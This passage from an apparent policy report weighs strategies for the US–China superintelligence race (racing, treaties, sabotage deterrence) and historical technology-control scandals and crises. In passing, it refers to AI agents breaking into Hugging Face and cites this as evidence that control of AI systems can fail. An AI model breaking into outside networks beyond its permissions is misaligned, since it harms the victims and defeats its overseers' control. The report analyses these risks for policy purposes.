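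This objection is strongest when a laboratory is close to superintelligence, because a rival has much less reason to risk war over a model that would not make anyone dominant. A government could also guard a model without hiding the project that builds it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a superintelligence project, because its electricity use, buildings, supply chains and researchers would reveal it. A government could guard the weights and still let its rival see how much compute it was using. But it could not easily keep out thieves without also keeping out saboteurs, so the objection still stands for anyone who relies on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

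### Make a deal

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the argument for racing but claim that those premises support the opposite policy. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if progress came in a sudden leap, so that rivals couldn't keep up, and if the system could defeat nuclear deterrence.

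A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A sudden leap in AI capability would also leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of something stronger than any army could be as bad as losing to China. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

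They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what is at stake, the United States might hide its progress, or China might think it could win the race. A theft of frontier weights would be evidence against the first two, because it would suggest that China is paying attention and that secrecy has failed. China would then stay out of a war only if it thought it could win the race. That requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety.

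The paper describes the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but prefers to race if the other races. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Two governments could therefore keep a treaty without perfect checks, even after a theft had destroyed most of their trust.

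These figures are illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. If it were above 10, each would gain by racing whenever the other held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off holding back. A government that was confident of controlling superintelligence might well put the value that high. A theft could lower it, though, because a country whose discoveries leak to its rival is not really racing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

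The argument is less relevant to officials who want a general lead in AI and have no plan to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman said in December 2024 that this was the dominant view in US politics. They do not think a treaty on AI in general would work, because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. They propose limiting only superintelligence projects, which they expect to be easy to detect because they need enormous data centres. They concede that checking compliance would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with much less compute.

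### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect fear to restrain the rivals even without mutual trust. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that alone had superintelligence could build weapons nobody could match, and that its rivals could not trust any promise about their use. The most likely way to get that far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and rapidly build better successors. Rivals would therefore watch for a recursion and, if they saw one starting, would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would not start a recursion, because it would lose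 the project. It might also come to prefer inspections, which would let it prove that it had nothing worth sabotaging.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, sabotage does not depend on retaliation, because the rival acts before the project is finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites two precedents, the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are a poor guide to what China and the United States would dare to do to each other.

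In this scheme, Hendrycks and colleagues treat stealing weights as one step in the escalation, and they regard security that could keep out a superpower as implausible and provocative. A stolen copy ends a monopoly without destroying anything. Theft would then be one of the milder ways to restore the balance, though Washington would probably see it as a disastrous failure of security.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a victim may also struggle to tell whether spies are watching its progress or stealing its secrets. Watching is unreliable too, because chips and data centres are easier to count than new algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington partly because it owed so much to algorithms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence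 and sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence is dangerous when visibility is poor, with or without their scheme, and that they propose inspections to improve it. This is a fair answer to the charge that deterrence creates the problem, but the inspections would have to be set up before they could help.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that the rivals could agree on what would justify an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research is too late a warning sign because it might leave little time to react. Companies could also approach it in steps too small to justify sabotage. An earlier threshold is difficult to set because abilities advance together. For example, a model built to write better software will usually be better at AI research too.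 Katzke and Futerman's treaty has the same weakness because it relies on distinguishing a superintelligence project from ordinary development.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a laboratory that gradually hands its research over to AI gives no signal as obvious as a power grid going down.

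MIRI's most damaging objection is that sabotage may only cause delay, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, including one based on the AI 2027 scenario, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either. If delay is not enough to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world, its rival must threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is still useful because it forces the racing country to spend heavily on protection, which reveals its intentions. Others could then consider "sober next steps", but the risk of war that MIRI identified would remain. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip production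 or at large concentrations of compute, which rivals can see.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely each step in this sequence is. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these estimates, which are one person's judgements, gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. Delaney notes that China may see no need for sabotage if it can still steal the latest weights. If successful theft halved the chance of sabotage to 30 per cent, the total would fall to about 13 per cent.

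### How the argument might look from Beijing

Each of these arguments assumes something about what Chinese leaders believe. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts recognize the strategic importance of AI as much as American ones do. Delaney is less sure, because more of the influential people in China seem to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts guide policy, a Chinese theft is more likely to be an ordinary attempt to catch up industrially than a bid for dominance. Beijing would then be less frightened by an American sprint, but also less willing to give up anything for a treaty against superintelligence.

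Chinese thinking on nuclear weapons points to a different reaction. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on American studies, report that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on both powers remaining vulnerable to each other. Such strategists would have reason to fear an American project that threatened to end this mutual vulnerability, and they might see a sealed laboratory as a sign of such a project. But these are Western accounts of Chinese views, and they are weak evidence of what China's leaders would do after a theft.

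Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is most relevant to how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence, a question on which Katzke and Futerman take no position. It is evidence that control can fail even in far less capable systems. But it does not show that superintelligence would bring military dominance, and without that premise there is much less reason to race for it or to threaten sabotage.

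## Past security scandals that led to tighter technology controls

Four scandals are especially relevant to how Washington has reacted when rivals obtained Western technology: the Canadian spy case of 1946; Klaus Fuchs's confession in 1950; the sale of Japanese and Norwegian machinery to the Soviet Union, which came out in 1987; and the satellite and Los Alamos affairs of 1998 and 1999. Soon after each one, the US government tightened a rule or sped up a weapons programme. But in each case the policy was already in dispute before the scandal broke, so the order of events matters.

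### The spy ring of 1946 and the Atomic Energy Act

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The Canadian government told President Truman within weeks, but the public did not hear of it until February 1946. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at a Canadian nuclear laboratory, who had given the Soviets a speck of enriched uranium. British police arrested him in March.

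By then Congress was well into writing a law on atomic energy. Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) places the hearings on Senator Brien McMahon's bill in January and February 1946, so they overlapped with the news of the spy ring. According to Time's *All Over Again*, the senators had already debated for five months and agreed that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, but they disagreed about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Senate passed the bill on 1 June, the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

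Congress would probably have passed a similar law without the scandal, but the scandal made it stricter. After the spy ring became public, senators rewrote the section of McMahon's draft on "dissemination" of information as a section on "control" of information. The final act allowed the death penalty for passing secrets to injure the United States. Its restrictions on sharing information made no exception for allies. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article, describes the rift this caused with Britain, which, like Canada, had contributed scientists and technology to the wartime project.

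The act did little to stop the Soviet Union, which already had the most important secrets. In 1945 Fuchs, a German-born physicist working for Britain at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact. In 1948, long after the act became law, he passed on the conclusions of an April 1946 Los Alamos conference about the hydrogen bomb. The act also could not undo what foreign scientists had already learned, and Britain went on alone, testing its own bomb in 1952. According to *Atomic Energy Acts*, President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 to share some nuclear material and knowledge with friendly nations, and a new act followed in 1954.

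### How much time the spies saved

The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that atomic spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Soviet physicists could have carried on without stolen information, but more slowly. American forecasts from the time provide a rough check. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that a group of physicists in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb around 1951. Arthur Compton, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, said in 1948 that it would take until at least 1952 and possibly until 1970. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949. If 1951 was a fair estimate for a project without spies, the spies saved about two years, but the forecasters may have underestimated Soviet industry.

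Some stolen facts helped the Soviets far more than others. In a study of the bomb's development, Ord (2022) found that the Soviets learned only through espionage, in 1943, that plutonium could be used for a bomb. They had also concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Spies then reported that the Americans and British were working with natural uranium. Knowing that it could be done was enough for Soviet physicists to reconsider and find the right arrangement almost immediately. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb was more detailed, and the Soviets copied that design for their first test.

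Spies could not supply the uranium, however, and in August 1945 Soviet planners did not know where they would get it. Holloway reports that a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, and that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them in finding and mining uranium. Problems with the first plutonium reactor closed it for a year. The 1949 test shocked Americans because it came so early, but Kurchatov had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947.

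Stolen information is also useless to a government that ignores it. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. On the eve of the first American test in July 1945, Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project but saw no urgent need to speed up their own, according to a profile of Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima, and the bomb's public use did more to start the race than four years of secret reports had.

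Efforts to keep secrets sometimes revealed information too. Ord recounts that in 1940 the Soviets guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from scientific journals. In 1945 the US government published an official account of its project, then cut a sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two and learned that reactor poisoning, in which by-products suppress the chain reaction, was a serious problem.

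### Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

The sequence of events supports a more limited claim than the one popular histories often make, that Fuchs's confession led Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, for example, says that the confession prompted an all-out programme.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early October 1949 | Truman apparently first hears of the "super-bomb" |
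| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs confesses in writing in London |
| 31 January | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
| Early February | The public learns of Fuchs's arrest |
| About 24 February | Stalin signs decrees for a Soviet hydrogen bomb |
| 10 March | Truman orders an all-out effort |

The campaign for the hydrogen bomb was almost four months old when Fuchs confessed. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes McMahon pressing Truman for a crash programme in the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, and suggests that Truman had little doubt about what he would have to decide. Public anger over Fuchs cannot have influenced the January announcement, because the public did not yet know about him.

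Truman and his advisers may have known of Fuchs's confession before Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. A history post from Oxford University Press says that Truman learned of it days earlier. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that on 31 January his three advisers discussed what Fuchs might have told the Russians, then voted two to one to go ahead. If these accounts are right, the confession gave Truman one more reason to approve the program, which he was already inclined to do.

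The evidence that the Fuchs scandal affected the March order is stronger. Truman's January decision left the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to work out the programme's size and speed, according to a memorandum by the acting defence secretary, Foster, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether Fuchs affected the January decision but says the revelations definitely influenced the March one. It quotes Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, who also thought Fuchs had an important influence. The scandal therefore probably affected the programme's speed but not the decision to go ahead.

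The Soviet government, in turn, reacted to Truman's announcement. It had received Fuchs's account of the American work in 1948, and in the summer of 1949 its own scientists recommended building a hydrogen bomb. Holloway says that Beria did not act on the recommendation until newspapers reported Truman's decision, and then immediately asked for draft decrees. A history page from the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant instead cites a Soviet order issued four days after Truman's March directive, but that order asked for progress reports on a programme Stalin had approved the month before.

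Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb was also much less useful than the plutonium bomb design he passed on. The Soviet Union had two groups working on the problem and gave the stolen material to only one. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, devised the "layer cake" design that the Soviets tested first, in August 1953. The Americans had no workable design yet in 1946, so Fuchs took mostly an unfinished idea. Someone who steals a laboratory's plans for its next AI model could also end up with an unfinished idea.

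### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

The next scandal also started with spies. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) recounts how John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy told the Soviet Union that American forces could track its submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet buyers then looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell them four large milling machines, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, provided the computers to run them. The sellers told licensing officials that the machines were for civilian use in Leningrad and had two controllable axes, when they had nine.

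The sales broke the rules of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies had agreed since 1950 on what not to sell to communist countries. CoCom was a voluntary arrangement with no treaty, about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. It could not punish a member that ignored its decisions.

Accounts of how the sale came to light conflict. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* summarises one in which an employee of the trading firm that arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues, then reported the sale to CoCom. Wrubel dates the blackmail to December 1985, but the public learned of the affair only when a Detroit newspaper published the story on 27 April 1987.

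Before the Toshiba disclosure, US policy had been moving toward looser export controls. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that a National Academy of Sciences study had encouraged supporters of looser controls, and that the disclosure had set them back. Congress was also working on a major trade bill amid widespread anger over Japanese imports, and some members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn.

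On 30 June the Senate voted down a permanent ban on Toshiba and Kongsberg products, by 78 votes to 19, and approved a milder amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have banned imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and that allies might become less willing to take part in CoCom. American companies that bought from Toshiba, including IBM, Motorola and Xerox, also lobbied against the amendment. In 1988 Congress passed a narrower law that banned imports from the two subsidiaries for three years, while the parent companies lost only their US government contracts.

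Japan and Norway had responded much sooner. In May 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. It then raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed extending the time limit for prosecuting violations from two years to ten. Nearly three years after the affair, the National Academies found Japan's controls far more rigorous than they had ever been. The threat of losing the American market probably contributed more to this tightening than the eventual sanctions, which came too late to explain it.

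The tighter rules' effect on the Soviet Union is less clear. A Pentagon official estimated that the machines had saved the Soviets seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. Japan disputed the damage, and Wrubel notes that Soviet engineers had made advances of their own. The Soviets also had other suppliers. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, writes that investigations found Kongsberg had been working with French, German, Italian and British firms since the early 1970s to sell them sensitive equipment. By the time the allies tightened their rules, the four machines had been in use for years. The stricter system was also short-lived, because the Soviet bloc collapsed and CoCom's members dissolved the organization in 1994.

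### Satellites, Los Alamos and the Cox Committee

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Loral engineers helped review the accident and sent their findings to China without the required licence. This raised fears that advice on making rockets more reliable would also improve Chinese missiles. Hughes, another American satellite maker, had given China similar help after a failed launch in 1995.

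The New York Times reported in April 1998 that prosecutors were investigating both companies. As in 1987, the scandal came after the government had loosened controls. In 1996 President Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters. The scandal was useful to the Republicans who controlled Congress, because Loral's chairman was a major donor to the Democrats.

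In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate. In October, before the committee had finished its work, Congress passed a law that returned satellites to the munitions list, which made them subject to the same licensing rules as weapons from March 1999. The Cox Committee completed its secret report in January 1999 and published a censored version in May. The report therefore cannot have caused the satellite rule, though it may have helped to keep it in place.

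Espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories became the bigger story in the spring of 1999. The Cox Committee claimed that China had stolen information on all the most advanced American warheads. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, lost his job in March after newspapers reported a suspected leak of warhead secrets. An intelligence review concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons work but had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of its deployed forces. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

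Congress responded to the scandal by creating a new agency, but that did not by itself make the laboratories secure. In June 1999 a presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman cited years of warnings about poor security and recommended taking the weapons programme out of the Energy Department's normal chain of command. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration that October, and it opened in March 2000. That spring, Los Alamos staff discovered that two hard drives of weapons data were missing, and later found them behind a photocopier. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant and reached the building where the government stores its highly enriched uranium. Two years later, a panel appointed by Congress judged that the reform had failed.

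The satellite rule kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but it also gave foreign manufacturers a selling point. A European company began to offer satellites without any American parts, which China could launch without US permission. Industry estimates vary, but most show the American share of world satellite sales falling by a third or more in the following years. Critics blamed the rule, but demand for communications satellites also slumped after 2000 and European competitors were getting stronger anyway, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to licensing. Meanwhile, China put an astronaut into orbit in 2003 and learned to build larger communications satellites itself. In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept its ban on exporting them to China.

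### Whether controls slowed their targets

Writers disagree about whether Cold War export controls worked. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits them with a critical part in the West's victory. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, an older critique, objects that about 40 per cent of US industrial exports required a licence, while other countries sold many of the same goods. Both sides can cite real cases, but neither can observe how the Soviet Union would have developed without controls. The evidence of theft is also ambiguous. Wrubel cites a US government estimate that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects benefited from Western technology in the 1980s. This suggests that the controls failed to stop a great deal of technology from reaching the Soviets, but also that the Soviets could not easily have developed it themselves.

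Uranium is a clearer example of both delay and substitution. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Within a year the Soviets had found large deposits in their zone of Germany, and in time they got all they needed. Overcoming the shortage still took an enormous amount of labour. They also had trouble enriching uranium and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says they would have built a simpler uranium bomb first if they had had the material. Instead they built the plutonium bomb, whose design Fuchs had given them. Denying a rival materials is therefore less effective when the rival can steal a design that does not need them.

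Other suppliers can undermine an export control, as happened with machine tools. In 1976 an American company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Wrubel recounts that Washington first refused, then relented because the Soviets could get similar presses from France. But France had never told CoCom about its sales, so CoCom rejected the American application. The company lost the sale, while the Soviets could still buy from France. The same could happen with AI chips if another country made comparable ones in quantity, though Huawei's small output in 2026 makes substitution much harder for China.

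### Scandals without new rules, and technology that copies itself

These four cases are well known because they led to stricter controls or a faster weapons programme, so they cannot show how often a scandal has such an effect. Neither the French presses nor a Japanese shipbuilder's $48.6 million sale of a floating dock led to a new rule, even though the dock was the largest in the Soviet Union and Japan's own Defense Agency had warned of its military uses. Japan's trade ministry let the export licence stand. The Toshiba affair did more serious damage, but it also came when a trade bill was before Congress and Japan was unpopular there. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the damage from that of the timing.

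Publicity seems to matter more than what officials know. Truman knew about Gouzenko's revelations for months before Congress rewrote the secrecy section, and the Pentagon was worried about the rocket advice well before the newspapers were. The hydrogen bomb decision of January 1950 is an exception, because it came before the Fuchs case was public. The two later scandals also stopped or reversed a loosening of controls. Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, so a scandal over Chinese use of American chips could have a similar effect.

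Copied software differs from the machinery in these cases. The Soviet contracts with Toshiba's broker included five years of service and spare parts, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines. After the affair became public, Norway ended its technical support and Japan banned further servicing and parts, so even a late control could make the machines less useful. A thief with a copy of an AI model's weights does not need the developer's engineers, can make more copies at almost no cost, and sends no shipment that customs officers could inspect.

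A bomb design is as easy to copy as an AI model's weights, but whoever has it must still find uranium and build reactors. Stolen weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a design, because the training is already done. Chip controls imposed after a theft could still limit how many copies of the model China runs at once. But running a few copies would take far fewer chips than training the model did, and China already has enough for that.

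## Past crises that led to agreed limits, and some that blocked them

Crises have also pushed rivals into agreements. The Cuban missile crisis, India's first nuclear test, the Chernobyl accident and the 2015 hacking of a US government office each came before a new international commitment. But in 1960 and 2023, spying incidents stopped meetings that governments had planned. Most of the agreements were narrower than their supporters wanted, and none capped how powerful a technology either side could build.

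### The missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers came close to war while their leaders' messages took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their heads of government. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* links this agreement to the crisis.

According to the history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), both governments had proposed faster communication between heads of government before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July. Both proposals were part of broad disarmament plans, and the Soviet Union would not separate its proposal from the rest of its plan. Two months after the crisis, the United States suggested that the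 two governments adopt a communications link on its own. The crisis helped to separate this small measure from the stalled disarmament plans.

The hotline required very little trust because neither side had to give up weapons or inspect anything. It consisted of teleprinters in Washington and Moscow, a telegraph circuit through London and three Nordic capitals, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean.

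The Partial Test Ban Treaty took much longer. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the demand for it to public fear of fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions. In 1954, fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Formal talks began that October, and the three powers stopped testing until September 1961.

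The test ban talks stalled over underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for 20 inspections a year, later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviets would usually accept no more than three. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they feared that inspectors would spy and discover how much Moscow had exaggerated the number of weapons it could deliver. Khrushchev more or less confirmed this in his memoirs, writing that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union relatively weak.

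The Cuban missile crisis made both sides more eager for a test ban treaty but did not resolve their dispute over inspections, so they agreed to a narrower treaty that left out underground tests. The United States had proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it. He accepted it on 2 July 1963 because, as the Arms Control Association explains, it avoided the question of inspections, since each side could detect explosions above ground without entering the other's territory. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August, about nine months after the crisis.

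The treaty ended atmospheric testing by those three countries, but France and China continued. It did little to slow the arms race between the superpowers, according to a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, although it made testing more expensive for newcomers. Burr and Montford think it helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground tests routine. Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. They approved it on conditions that included further testing. A similar bargain on AI might restrict activities that each government can observe from outside, such as the release of dangerous models, but not training inside guarded data centres.

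Both sides had motives for the 1963 test ban treaty besides fear of war. Kennedy hoped it would put pressure on China, which was close to its first nuclear test, and his advisers considered joint military action with the Soviets against the Chinese programme. The Soviets wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Washington and Beijing may now have a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists. But the treaty is an awkward model to offer Beijing, because China saw it as a move against itself.

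### India's nuclear test and the suppliers' club

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for nuclear sales.

This proposal also came before the incident. A US government committee recommended talks among suppliers on 25 March, about eight weeks before the test, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). An existing committee of exporters kept a list of equipment to be sold only under safeguards, meaning inspections to check that the buyer does not use it for weapons. But the list did not cover the technology for enriching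 uranium or extracting plutonium, and France was not a member of the committee.

France was reluctant to join the new group too, because it feared that poorer countries would see it as a cartel. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, persuaded France to join by promising that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone. Those promises weakened the rules. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, not only those that used imported goods, but France refused and Kissinger did not press the point. The guidelines that the suppliers completed in November 1975 were voluntary, and George Vest, a senior US official, noted that they could not stop a country from developing nuclear weapons by itself.

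The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. They started again only after the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme, and then adopted the stricter inspections that Canada had wanted. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 members today.

The founders restricted what they sold to others without accepting any limit on their own weapons. A chip-export agreement between Washington and its allies would resemble this more closely than an agreement between Washington and Beijing would. The Soviet Union could join because it was a potential seller, whereas China is mainly a buyer of advanced chips. A suppliers' agreement that included China would have to cover something both countries export, such as open-weight models.

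### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government took almost three days to disclose the accident. Five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires countries to warn others of nuclear accidents that may send radiation across a border, and the other sets out how to ask for and provide help.

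They could move quickly because much of the work was already done. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes IAEA guidelines on both subjects from 1984 and 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that Soviet officials had helped draft the reporting guidelines. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August to write the conventions. The notification convention came into force in October.

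Under that convention, a government must report when and where the accident happened, its likely cause, how much radiation escaped and where it may spread. It has to do this only if the accident could affect safety in another country, and it will usually be the first to judge whether it could. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said the warning about Chernobyl was delayed because officials had not realised how large the accident was or that contamination would cross the border. If he was right, the same rule might not have produced an earlier warning. The Netherlands suggested requiring reports of every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, which would have been easier to apply, but the conference put off that proposal. It also left accidents with nuclear weapons out of the convention. The five nuclear powers promised to disclose any that were likely to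 affect a neighbour.

Chernobyl is the case most like a break-in by an AI agent, and the notification convention is the agreement most like the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. A developer whose agent breaks into another network may also be slow to understand what has happened. A duty to warn would therefore work better if it were triggered by something easy to observe, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission.

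### The pledge of 2015 against commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a US–China agreement after a digital theft dates from 2015. That June, the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into its personnel office. They turned out to have taken more than 21 million records, and US officials blamed China.

The United States was already trying to stop a different kind of hacking, the theft of American companies' secrets. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with such theft, and the dispute led to the suspension of a joint working group on cyber issues, according to International Business Times' *Cybersecurity high on agenda at US-Chinese talks*. In April 2015 President Obama gave his government the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers. By the end of August, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's first state visit, the government was considering "unprecedented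 economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals, according to *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* (Hackett, 2015). Gant News noted that the new power did not cover ordinary spying on governments, such as the personnel-office breach, but that the breach was still part of the background to the decision.

In September Xi sent an envoy, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington. After all-night talks, the two sides reportedly reached "substantial agreement", and the Obama administration put the sanctions on hold. Fortune (2015) cited an anonymous official who explained that the administration did not want to cast a shadow over Xi's visit.

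On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies" (Conventus Law, 2015). Rennack and Theohary, in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, list three other promises: to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, to work on international norms, and to hold a high-level dialogue. The Associated Press' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) reported that Obama threatened sanctions again the same day.

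The pledge would not have forbidden the personnel-office breach, because it still allowed governments to spy on each other. It also required no change from the United States if, as Obama said, his government did not hack for commercial gain. China made the main concession, under threat. Xi could agree without admitting anything, because he had always denied that his government supported such hacking.

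FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the best public evidence of whether the hacking stopped. The American security company examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and a Washington Post article quoted by China Digital Times (2016) gave some of the report's monthly counts.

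| Month | Active break-ins by suspected China-based groups |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| September 2015 | The pledge (no count published in these reports) |
| April 2016 | A handful |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

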